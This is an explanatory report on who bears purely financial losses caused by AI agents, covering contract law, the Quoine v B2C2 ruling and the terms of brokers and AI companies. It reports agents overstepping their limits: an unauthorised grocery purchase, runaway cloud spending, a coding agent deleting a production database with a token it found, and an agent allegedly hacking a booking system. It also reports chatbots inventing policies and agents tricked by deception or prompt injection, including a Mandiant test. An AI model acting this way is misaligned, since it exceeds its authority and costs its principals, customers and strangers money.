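# Purely financial losses caused by AI agents: who bears them and how to limit them

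## What a purely financial loss is and how AI agents cause one

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order, with little or no human approval of each step. People and firms use agents to shop, buy supplies, rent computing power, trade and bargain. When one of these agents fails, somebody usually loses money, but nobody is injured and nothing is damaged. Lawyers call this a pure economic loss, meaning one that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

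Most accidents cost money, but only some of those losses are purely financial. Suppose a delivery robot runs into a parked van. The van's owner spends $2,000 on repairs and loses $1,500 of work while the van is in the garage. Both losses follow from damage to the owner's property, and a court that awards the repair costs will usually award the lost income too. A café that relied on the van to deliver its bread has to close for the day and loses $800. The robot didn't damage anything the café owns, so the café's loss is purely financial. In common-law countries, the café will probably recover nothing from the robot's operator because of a group of doctrines called the economic loss rule. A firm whose AI agent overpays for stock is more like the café than the van's owner, because it loses money without any physical damage.

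### The parties in the chain

Definitions of an AI agent vary. For questions of liability, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), focuses on how far the system runs without human intervention, whether it plans its own steps, and what its tools let it change in the world. The size of the possible loss depends largely on these tools. If a chatbot recommends a bad purchase, a person still decides whether to make it, but an agent with a stored card number can complete the purchase itself.

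Several companies are usually involved in building and running an agent. The model developer makes the underlying AI model. Tool providers supply the services that the agent uses, such as a search engine, a database or a cloud computing account. The provider builds the agent and offers it to customers, sometimes on another company's platform. A deployer is a business that uses the agent for its own purposes, for instance to buy supplies or answer customers. The principal is the person or firm for whom the agent acts, and a principal who is a consumer is called the user. A company whose purchasing agent orders parts is both deployer and principal.

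The counterparty is the person or firm that sells to the agent, trades with it or bargains against it. A payment firm or broker acts as an intermediary, moving the money or placing the trade. Third parties have no dealings with any of these but may still lose money because of what the agent does.

An AI agent is not a legal person. It cannot own anything or be sued, so a person or company bears any money it loses. The lawyers, academics and officials whom IMDA convened expected that, if the market decides who bears the risk, the parties with the least bargaining power may end up accepting most of it. They also noted that, of the parties involved, the model developer has the most influence over how the agent generally behaves but knows the least about what any one customer will use it for.

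### What agents may do with money at the end of 2026

In practice, the main limit on an agent's spending is the access its principal gives it. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says consumers can let a shopping assistant such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping place orders for them, but warns that the user is generally liable when the assistant orders the wrong thing. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reported in October that some of the world's biggest banks have told customers to be careful with such tools. Firms give agents broader access. For example, Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI in real businesses, opened a shop and gave an agent called Luna control of the shop's hiring, stocking and ordering.

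AI agents' ability to spend is more developed than the records needed to settle disputes about their purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of technical rules for purchases by agents, creates records of what each participant saw. These help to establish what happened, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help a user whose agent has bought something the user never approved. Similarly, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Panellists discussed this gap in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls consumers' legal protections "murky".

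### How an agent loses money

Most of the known cases are ones that a victim, a journalist or a security firm chose to publish. They are good evidence of how these losses happen, but they don't support a reliable estimate of how often.

The simplest failure is an agent that goes beyond its instructions or misreads them. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reporter Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent, and had logged it into an online grocery account. Operator spent $31.43 of his money on a dozen eggs. He had never authorised it to buy anything on its own, and an OpenAI safeguard should have required his express permission before any irreversible step. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, observes that the same failure could have allowed a much larger purchase. That seems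 right, because the amount depended on what the grocery shop sold and the safeguard that failed had nothing to do with price.

An agent can also follow its instructions and still strike a bad bargain. Thirty-one dollars would have been a high price for a dozen eggs even if Fowler had approved the purchase in principle. These losses are hard to spot because the bill looks like any other. The loss is the difference between what the agent paid and what a competent buyer would have paid, and nobody observes the second price outside a laboratory. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on agent bargaining, and very little comes from firms' accounts.

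Other losses begin with deception. The counterparty may persuade the agent to accept a bad deal, or someone may plant text in a web page or document that the agent treats as an instruction (prompt injection). In December 2023, users of a Chevrolet dealership's customer-service chatbot got it to agree to sell a Chevy Tahoe worth about $70,000 for $1 and to call the deal "a legally binding offer". The chatbot had no way to transfer a car, and the dealership quickly disabled it. Agents that can make payments fall for similar tricks. The cryptocurrency agent Lobstar Wilde, for example, sent a large holding of tokens to a stranger who had asked it for money.

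*One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security test in which Google's Mandiant unit persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise. The assistant then copied sensitive code to an outside account that the testers controlled. The company had already approved both the destination site and the assistant's right to copy files, so a rule that blocked forbidden actions would not have stopped the copying.

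### Spending without limit

Runaway spending on computing has produced the clearest figures so far, because it ends in an invoice. The $50,000 bill in Pogorelec's headline comes from the same Mandiant report. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a post on the blog of the AI firm Workloft, gives the details. A global financial-services company had an agent reconciling anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to fix the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, and each attempt set off more paid requests to outside services. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 requests, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

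In a smaller case from May 2026, the operator of an AI agent paid only part of the bill it ran up. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes how the operator gave the agent full access to an account with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. Members of that community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. The agent rented five large machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with other services, and then repeatedly ran its set-up template, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator found out a day later, when a charge of $6,531.30 appeared on their card. AWS later agreed to take $1,894, so the operator bore 29% of the original bill and AWS gave up the rest. AWS made this concession in a negotiation, and nothing in the episode suggests that the operator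 had a right to it.

Large companies can also suffer these losses. Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on coding work by Anthropic's Claude, and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Agents overspend partly because their instructions can leave out cost. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to build the best app it can with certain features. The request does not mention money, although the person obviously cares about it, and people tend to underestimate how quickly the costs mount. Colleagues told Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen about one student who used up an entire course's computing budget. A simple usage limit stops the bill from growing but can also waste money, since the agent may reach the limit halfway through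 a task and leave the customer paying for useless work.

Some surprising bills come from theft rather than from an agent's actions. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency, with a normal AWS bill of $10 to $15 a month, that was charged $14,000 for one day after thieves copied its access keys and used them to run Claude models. The bill looks much like the DN42 operator's, but the agency's complaint is about an outsider stealing the service.

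### Losses to customers and strangers

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is probably the best-known agent failure of the year, and it involved most of the chain. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using a coding agent from Cursor (the provider) that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic (the model developer). It kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a login problem and responded by deleting a storage volume. Within about nine seconds, the live database was gone, together with the backups that PocketOS could see.

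Each company in the chain could blame another. Crane complained that Railway's system had not required confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that the customer's agent had held an access token with full permissions. According to Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab, the agent had found that token on disk and sent its command by a route that deleted data immediately, whereas Railway's dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours so that users could change their minds. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. It restored the data from separate disaster backups within 30 minutes of speaking to Crane.

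Crane gave no dollar figure for the damage, but described a 30-hour crisis and the loss of three months of reservations, which were later recovered. The outage also effectively halted business for some clients, according to MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Lawyers can argue about whether a deleted database is damaged property, and PocketOS's own loss is purely financial only if it is not. The loss is more clearly purely financial for a rental company that lost bookings because its supplier's system was down.

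A deployer's customers can lose money by believing what its agent tells them. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after travelling. He bought full-price tickets, but the airline refused the discount because its actual policy required a request before the trip. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. In April 2025, Cursor's support chatbot invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many customers cancelled, and Cursor apologised and issued refunds. In both cases, the company that deployed the chatbot ultimately bore the loss.

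The stranger is in a weaker position, with no purchase or subscription to complain about. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* mentions an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and pushed another customer out. That customer had no contract with the user, the provider or the model developer. A missed class is worth very little, but someone who lost a scarce shipment or a business booking this way would have no contract with them either.

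### A worked example: the order for 500 units

One invented case makes it easier to compare rules about who should pay. A firm tells its AI purchasing agent to buy 50 units of a part at $40 each, but the agent orders 500. The seller ships them and does not accept returns. The firm keeps the 50 units it needed and sells the other 450 for $25 each, the best price it can get. It paid $18,000 for the surplus and recovers $11,250, so it loses $6,750.

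If each unit cost $30 to make, the seller earned $10 on each of the 450 units that the firm never wanted, or $4,500 in total. That part of the firm's loss is a transfer, because the seller now has the money. The remaining $2,250 is a real loss, with no matching gain to anyone, because the seller used $30 of labour and materials to make each unit, which was worth only $25 to the people who finally bought it.

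The split depends entirely on the seller's costs. The firm's loss stays the same in every row below.

| Cost to make each unit | Firm's loss | Seller's gain | Real loss to the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $6,750 | $6,750 | $0 |
| $30 | $6,750 | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| $40 | $6,750 | $0 | $6,750 |

These figures leave out the hours the firm's staff spend selling off the surplus, which are a real loss too. The seller's gain is smaller than shown if the 450 cheap units replace sales it would otherwise have made at $40.

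When one party suffers a purely financial loss, another often gains, sometimes by nearly as much. Property damage is different, because nobody gains the $2,000 in value that the van loses when the robot dents it. If the Chevrolet dealership had honoured its chatbot's offer, it would have lost about $70,000 and one customer would have gained about $70,000, with no damage to the car. The DN42 bill was also largely a transfer, in this case to AWS, to the extent that the machines would otherwise have stood idle.

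The distinction affects how much is worth spending on prevention. Suppose an extra check costs $4,000 and would certainly have stopped the order for 500 units. Buying it makes sense for the firm, which would avoid a $6,750 loss. But the firm and the seller together would be $1,750 worse off, because the check would prevent only $2,250 of waste. A rule that makes a third company, such as the agent's provider, pay the firm's full $6,750 gives that company the same reason to spend too much on prevention. This is one of the older economic arguments for imposing liability more cautiously for pure economic loss than for physical damage.

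The argument has limits, because the seller's gain does not help a small firm that cannot meet its payroll after the mistake. Transfers also change how people behave. A seller who earns $4,500 from an extra zero has no financial reason to query an order ten times the usual size, and has some reason to design a checkout page on which agents make such mistakes more often. Buyers would then pay for defences against such pages. The money sellers and buyers spent this way would be a real loss, and the $2,250 does not include it.

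## Whether the principal is bound by the agent's deal

After a bad purchase, the first question is whether the contract binds the principal. If it does not, the principal can return the goods and get the money back without proving that anyone was careless. If it does, the principal owes the price and can only try to recover the loss from someone else, such as the provider. When an AI agent buys through its principal's own account, the contract usually binds the principal.

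No court appears to have decided a case directly about this kind of AI, according to a case law review in Solicitors Journal. The tribunal that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice applied the law of negligence and did not decide whether a chatbot had made a contract. Lawyers therefore rely on statutes written for simpler software and one important case about trading programs.

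### Why the law treats an AI agent as a tool

In law, an agent is a person whom someone else, the principal, authorises to deal with third parties. Both are legal persons, so both can owe money. If a human agent buys something by claiming authority they don't have, the seller can usually sue the agent. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the seller cannot sue it.

Courts and legislatures avoid the problem by treating software as the tool of whoever uses it. The idea is older than AI. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English court treated the ticket machine at a car park as the means by which the operator and the customer made their contract, not as a party to it.

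In one respect this approach is harder on the principal than agency law would be. An employer can argue that an employee who ignored instructions had no authority to make the deal, but a person whose tool does something odd has no obvious equivalent argument. Courts might apply agency law's rules on authority to AI agents, though the lawyers IMDA convened considered agency law only briefly before concentrating on contract and negligence.

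### The American statutes

The main American rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model text. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Section 14, enacted in Minnesota as *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (2025), allows two such programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program can also form a contract with a person.

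Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if the record "was the act of the person", and the drafters explained that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent. One of their examples was a computer programmed to order goods when stock reaches a certain level. In their view, the intention a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more limited. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Other law determines whether the action is attributable.

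The most generous rule in section 10 of UETA, which covers errors, lets a person who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must give prompt notice, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract. The rule covers only errors that a human makes, so it would protect a shopper who typed 500 instead of 50 at an automated checkout with no confirmation page, but not a shopper whose own AI agent made the same mistake.

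Two other rules cover machine errors. In the drafters' example, a buyer orders 100 widgets, but the buyer's computer system changes the number to 1,000. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for catching errors and only one of them follows it, that party may escape an erroneous order that the procedure would have caught. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies.

### The UNCITRAL model law and unexpected actions

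The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce has influenced the law in more than 100 jurisdictions. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer Commonwealth text meant to help countries adopt the 1996 law's successors, including the one on automated contracting.

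Unlike UETA, the Model Law expressly covers systems that operate in a "non-deterministic manner", meaning the same input can produce different outputs. Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract merely because no person reviewed what the system did. Under Article 7, the parties may agree on how to attribute a system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

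The official guide, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law, explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The reporter Geoffrey Fowler, whose experimental agent bought eggs without permission, could argue that he was using it to look for eggs and not to buy them. But the agent was logged into his account and working on his errand, and it's hard to see who had a stronger link to the order. (Whether he authorised the payment is a separate question, under payment law.)

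Even when an agent's action is attributed to the principal, the other party may be unable to rely on it, for instance to claim that it created a contract. Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on the action if the principal could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the principal did not expect it.

Article 8 of the Model Law is optional and appears in square brackets. During the drafting, some thought that existing contract law already dealt with unexpected actions and that a special rule might interfere with it. Even where a country enacts Article 8, the parties can agree that it won't apply. A large online marketplace could therefore exclude it in its standard terms, unless consumer law forbids this.

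### Quoine v B2C2: the trades

The most detailed court ruling on a deal between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, which are standing offers to buy and sell that let other customers trade at any time. B2C2 was a trading firm that used the exchange through its own software.

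On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed its orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. By 19 April, so few existing orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers, who had borrowed ether to trade, might not be able to repay it. The software then began buying ether for them at the best available price.

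The best available price soon came from B2C2. Its software normally set prices from other traders' orders, and its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders. Thirteen trades went through at 10 bitcoin or just under, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,092 bitcoin. The two customers didn't have that much, so their balances went negative.

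Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's conditions that made filled orders "irreversible". Quoine had posted a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the warning had not become part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades resulted from a mistake.

### The programmer's knowledge or the reasonable trader's reaction

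Singapore law offers two ways out of a contract when only one side is mistaken. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. Under equity, which is more flexible, a court may set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to doubt that the second option exists in England.

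Four of the five judges rejected Quoine's argument. They held that the customers had made no mistake about the terms, because both programs had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances.

The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output, and no human had known about the trades as they happened. The judges therefore asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also count, so a programmer could not discover a fault and simply leave the software running.

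The evidence favoured Boonen. He had included the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions. He had also reduced it twice, from a very high figure to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. The trial judge found his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. His test was whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could have thought the trades resulted from anything other than a serious error. Boonen had effectively answered this when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought the majority's test required the programmer to predict the future.

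### Applying the two tests to AI agents

The majority's test works when a programmer chose the price, because a court can ask the programmer why. Boonen chose 10 bitcoin and could explain his choice. An agent built on an AI model may agree to a price that nobody chose. Suppose a buyer's agent offers $400 for a $40 part, and the seller's agent accepts overnight while the seller's staff are asleep. The model developer has never heard of the part, and the provider wrote only general instructions about bargaining. Nobody on the seller's side knew of a mistake, so under the majority's test the seller apparently keeps the money, even if the price is absurd.

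Two critics of the trial judgment, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had warned against shielding everyone who trades by algorithm from claims of mistake. The majority replied that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not its details. That answer is fair for a program with a fixed fallback price, but much less convincing for a model that can make thousands of kinds of deal. IMDA points to the opposite danger, that whoever controls an agent may disclaim responsibility because the agent behaved unexpectedly.

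A court could apply the majority's test to the business running the agent instead of the programmer. A seller who told its agent to accept obvious errors quickly would then lose. But a seller who never thought about errors would keep the windfall, which gives sellers a reason not to think about them. The agent's written reasoning might also contain a remark that an order looks wrong. No court has decided whether such a remark counts as the seller's knowledge, and IMDA notes that such reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its output.

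Mance's test doesn't require a court to identify a programmer, but it makes it harder to know which deals will be upheld. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but a price 30% too high or an order ten times the usual size is harder to judge, and a seller has to decide whether to ship before any court has ruled. Undoing a deal can also affect third parties. Before Quoine cancelled the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin.

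Mance answered that a court using equity can refuse to undo a deal when undoing it would harm an innocent third party. That makes the result fairer but no more predictable. The majority thought that traders who wanted a chance to review their deals should have bargained for one, and many exchanges do have rules for cancelling erroneous trades. The majority's argument is weaker for an ordinary buyer using a shopping agent, who usually has to accept the seller's terms.

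### Ways to undo a deal

The principal's most promising ground for escaping a deal is a mistake the other side knew about. If someone had tried to enforce the Chevrolet chatbot's offer of a $70,000 car for $1, the dealership could have argued that no customer believed it meant to sell at that price. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), an English court refused to hold sellers to an obviously mistaken offer because the buyer could not reasonably have thought they meant it. The mistaken party can have an easier case under American law than under Singapore's common-law rule, since it may be enough that the other side had reason to know of the mistake.

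The mistake must usually be about the terms, not just the reasons for agreeing to them. In an English shipping case from 2008, one company settled a claim after using the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other company noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement stood because the date was not one of its terms. A firm that tells its AI agent to buy 50 units has a good argument that an order for 500 misstates the quantity. If it tells the agent to buy whatever the firm needs, and the agent overestimates demand, the mistake is probably only about the reasons for the order.

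The principal may also be able to escape the deal because the agent lacked authority, if courts apply the rules for human agents. But under those rules, even without actual permission, a principal is bound if its own conduct leads the seller to reasonably believe that the agent may make the deal. Lawyers call this apparent authority. A company login and a stored card would normally be enough to create it. A private spending limit doesn't help the principal, because the seller has never seen it. A firm is in a much better position if it has told its supplier that its agent may spend no more than $5,000 per order.

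The parties can also agree in advance on a right to rescind, or cancel, a completed deal. IMDA gives the example of a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week and whose contracts allow it to reverse them within that week. This is the most dependable protection, because the company doesn't have to prove what anyone knew. But the seller can't be sure of the sale for a week, and may charge for that or refuse the term.

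### The order for 500 units

In the earlier example, a firm's agent ordered 500 parts at $40 each instead of 50. The seller might have had no reason to suspect an error, because the firm was a new customer and other customers often order several hundred. Alternatively, the firm might have ordered exactly 50 every month for two years, and a sales clerk might have written to a colleague, "They've added a zero. Ship it before they notice."

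| Ground for undoing the deal | Seller had no reason to suspect | Seller plainly knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake known to the other side | Fails | Should succeed |
| Lack of apparent authority | Fails, because the firm gave the agent its account | Should succeed if the seller knew the agent had no permission for such an order |
| No chance to correct an error (UETA section 10) | Fails, because no human made the error | Fails for the same reason |
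| Unexpected action (Article 8, where enacted) | Fails | Should succeed, unless the parties excluded it |
| Agreed right to rescind | Succeeds, if the firm acts in time | Succeeds, if the firm acts in time |

With an unsuspecting seller and no right to rescind, the firm owes the full $20,000 and bears the whole $6,750 loss.

If the seller knew, the firm should be able to return all 500 parts, recover its $20,000 and place a new order for 50. It should do this promptly, without first selling any of the surplus, because a court may treat such a sale as acceptance of the deal. The seller is then left with 450 surplus parts. If they cost $30 each to make and the seller can also get only $25 each for them, it bears the real loss of $2,250, which it could have avoided by querying the order before making the parts.

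The result is much less certain if the seller's own AI agent accepted the regular customer's order and no employee saw it. Under the majority's test in *Quoine*, the customer would probably lose unless someone had set up the seller's agent to exploit such errors. The customer would have a better chance under Mance's test, but it could still lose, because firms sometimes order ten times the usual amount on purpose, for instance before a price rise, whereas nobody knowingly pays 250 times the market rate.

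## How terms of service leave the loss with the user

If the seller is entitled to its $20,000, the firm that wanted 50 parts and received 500 has to recover its loss from someone else, most obviously the provider of the purchasing agent. But the firm probably accepted the provider's contract by ticking a box, and such contracts usually leave the customer with almost all of the loss.

### What each clause does

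The seven-page *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* from Public, an American retail broker, contains most of the clauses that matter. Customers describe a trading plan in plain English, and an AI tool turns it into instructions on a confirmation screen. Once the customer approves the instructions, the trades run automatically until the customer or Public stops them. Public does not warn the customer before each trade, and nobody can cancel a trade afterwards.

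Public supplies the tool "as is", meaning it makes no promise about quality. Without those words, the law in many places would add a promise that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose, and a customer could sue if it failed. Public also tells customers that they "should not rely on the Services and Output", even though the tool is designed to trade unsupervised.

The clause on responsibility for the agent's actions makes the customer solely responsible for orders placed under the instructions and for checking every detail on the confirmation screen, including whether the AI has misread the plan. Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use*, which cover the cryptocurrency company's tools for agents, go further. They make users responsible for their agents "even without your specific instructions", and for any agents that those agents create, so a user would find it hard to argue to Circle that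 the agent had exceeded its authority.

An **assumption of risk** clause is meant to defeat negligence claims. In many legal systems, a person who knowingly accepts a risk can lose the right to sue someone whose carelessness made it worse. Under Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents".

An **exclusion of indirect loss** removes whole categories of damage, whatever their size. Direct loss follows naturally from the breach, while indirect loss depends on the customer's particular circumstances. If the provider promised an agent that orders the right quantity, the $6,750 that the firm lost on the surplus parts is probably direct. If the firm also missed a profitable job because its cash was tied up in those parts, the lost profit is more likely to be indirect. Lawyers often disagree about which losses are indirect, so many contracts,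 including Public's, mention lost profits by name.

The **cap** limits any remaining liability. Public caps its liability at the amount the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, so a customer who paid nothing would get no compensation.

Public's terms exclude liability for damages related to "Content", which they define to include the AI's interpretations and confirmations. If the AI misinterprets an instruction, Public can therefore argue that it owes nothing and that the liability cap is irrelevant.

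Public's terms include an **indemnity**, a clause that requires customers to cover the company's losses and legal fees from any claim related to their use of the service. The clause applies even if the customer did nothing wrong, and the liability cap protects only Public. If an agent harmed a stranger who then sued Public, Public could make the customer pay its legal fees and any damages.

**Compulsory arbitration** moves disputes from the courts to a private arbitrator, whose decision is usually final. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (2026) requires it of American customers who reach their accounts through another company's app, and makes them give up class actions. Class actions matter most when each person's loss is small. If one fault costs 10,000 users $50 each, the total is $500,000, but hardly anyone will start an arbitration over $50.

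### What the firm recovers under a cap

Suppose the firm pays $20 a month for its purchasing agent, and the provider caps damages at twelve months' fees. The firm proves that the provider broke the contract, and the arbitrator accepts that the whole $6,750 is direct loss. The firm still receives only $240 and bears the remaining $6,510, or 96% of the loss.

The cap makes no difference to a $200 mistake. If the agent instead ran up a $50,000 cloud bill, the firm would bear $49,760 of it. For the cap to cover the full $6,750, the firm would have to pay $562.50 a month.

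These figures also leave out the cost of making the claim. An hour or so of a lawyer's time could use up the $240, so a sensible firm would probably not pursue it. The cap then protects the provider even from customers with a good case.

### The brokers' and AI companies' terms

Retail brokers started offering agents widely in 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. According to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, Webull supplies its tools "as is" and makes users responsible for checking orders before they go through.

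Composer provides SoFi's automated trading. Its *Terms of Service* exclude liability unusually broadly, covering direct as well as indirect damages and specifically mentioning trading losses. Composer concedes that some of these exclusions may not apply in states that restrict them.

The companies that make the underlying models have similar terms. Anthropic makes users responsible for all "Actions", its term for what its Claude models do on their behalf. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic also warns that these actions may not "operate as you intended". OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100, according to ConductAtlas's copy of its terms, so even someone using the free version could in principle recover something.

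The Loyal Agents project surveyed consumer terms from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found that paying for a better plan did not materially change who bore the risk.

| Company and date of terms | Position when the agent makes a mistake | Limit on the company's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood (undated) | User assumes all risk of the agent's trades | Not responsible for losses from the agent's decisions |
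| Public (undated) | User solely responsible for orders and for checking them | Nothing for damages related to the AI's output; otherwise twelve months' fees |
| SoFi's Composer (undated) | User responsible for the results of trades | Excludes direct and indirect damages, including trading losses |
| Webull (described by Finder in 2026) | User must check orders and watch positions | Tools supplied "as is" |
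| Coinbase, through another company's app (July 2026) | User responsible for all activity in the account | Not liable for losses from delays or failed orders |
| OpenAI (January 2026) | User bears the risk of using the output, according to Loyal Agents | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic (May 2026) | User responsible for all the agent's actions | No promise that actions will be free of errors |
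| Google (May 2024) | Service supplied "as is", according to Loyal Agents | Capped under Google's general terms |

Public's agreement, Robinhood's overview and Composer's terms contain no promise to refund a trade that the agent got wrong. Coinbase launched its own service for agents in June with a post that emphasised the user's control and compared the service to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. The post did not offer refunds either.

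Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which the company expects will help resolve disputes, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. Even if the comparison proves that the agent disobeyed, the customer has still agreed to bear the loss.

Users of shopping agents are little better protected. Kiplinger warned that users of Amazon's assistant generally pay for a wrong order, although a shop's returns policy may help. According to ConductAtlas, Perplexity does not promise that its descriptions of what is for sale are accurate or current.

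### When two companies both disclaim the loss

A customer who connects Claude to a Robinhood account has a contract with each company. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that the broker does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. Anthropic holds the user responsible for what Claude does. If Claude buys the wrong shares, each company can cite a clause that puts the loss on the user, regardless of what the other company agreed.

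Under Coinbase's terms of service, customers authorise the provider of a third-party app to act as their agent, in the legal sense, and accept that the provider is not Coinbase's agent. An instruction from a faulty app therefore counts as the customer's own.

Companies that supply the agent themselves may not accept more responsibility, judging by Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*. Robinhood wrote it for employees testing an unreleased agent, and its customers may get better terms. Robinhood built the tools and the account connection, but attributes the agent's output to the outside company whose model it uses. Testers are responsible for trades made without their approval, even while the approval setting is "not functioning as intended". A dissatisfied tester's only remedy is to stop using the agent, unless the ordinary customer agreement provides another.

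These clauses settle matters only between the company and its customer. Husch Blackwell lawyers, writing on LexBlog, point out that Robinhood's disclosures leave open whether anyone in the chain is legally an investment adviser or a broker, and so has the duties of one. In June, two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), cited disclaimers like these when they asked the Securities and Exchange Commission about agentic trading.

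### Business software contracts

Companies that buy agents for their own operations often start from similar terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual contract, in which the supplier provides software "as is", accepts no liability for lost profits or lost data, and caps its total liability at the customer's fees. The customer may bear the whole loss even if it set the agent up correctly.

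The exclusions cover many of the losses that a faulty agent is most likely to cause. The law firm's examples include profits lost on a mispriced product, revenue lost during a disruption, and a deleted database. Software suppliers sometimes offer an indemnity, but it usually covers only claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property. It would not help a company whose agent had placed wrong orders or misled customers.

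These contracts can also make it hard to find out what happened. Many were written when software did only what a person told it to, and they give the customer no right to see the agent's logs or to get the supplier's help in investigating. Without the logs, a customer may be unable to prove a breach and so may recover nothing, however high the liability cap is.

Large customers can negotiate better terms. Clifford Chance suggests asking for specific promises about how the agent will perform, wider indemnities, higher caps, better protection for the most important losses and a right to audit. This is realistic for a company that pays substantial fees or does a lot of other business with the supplier, but much less so for one buying a standard product. Clifford Chance expects suppliers' terms to improve as more businesses adopt agents, as happened with online software.

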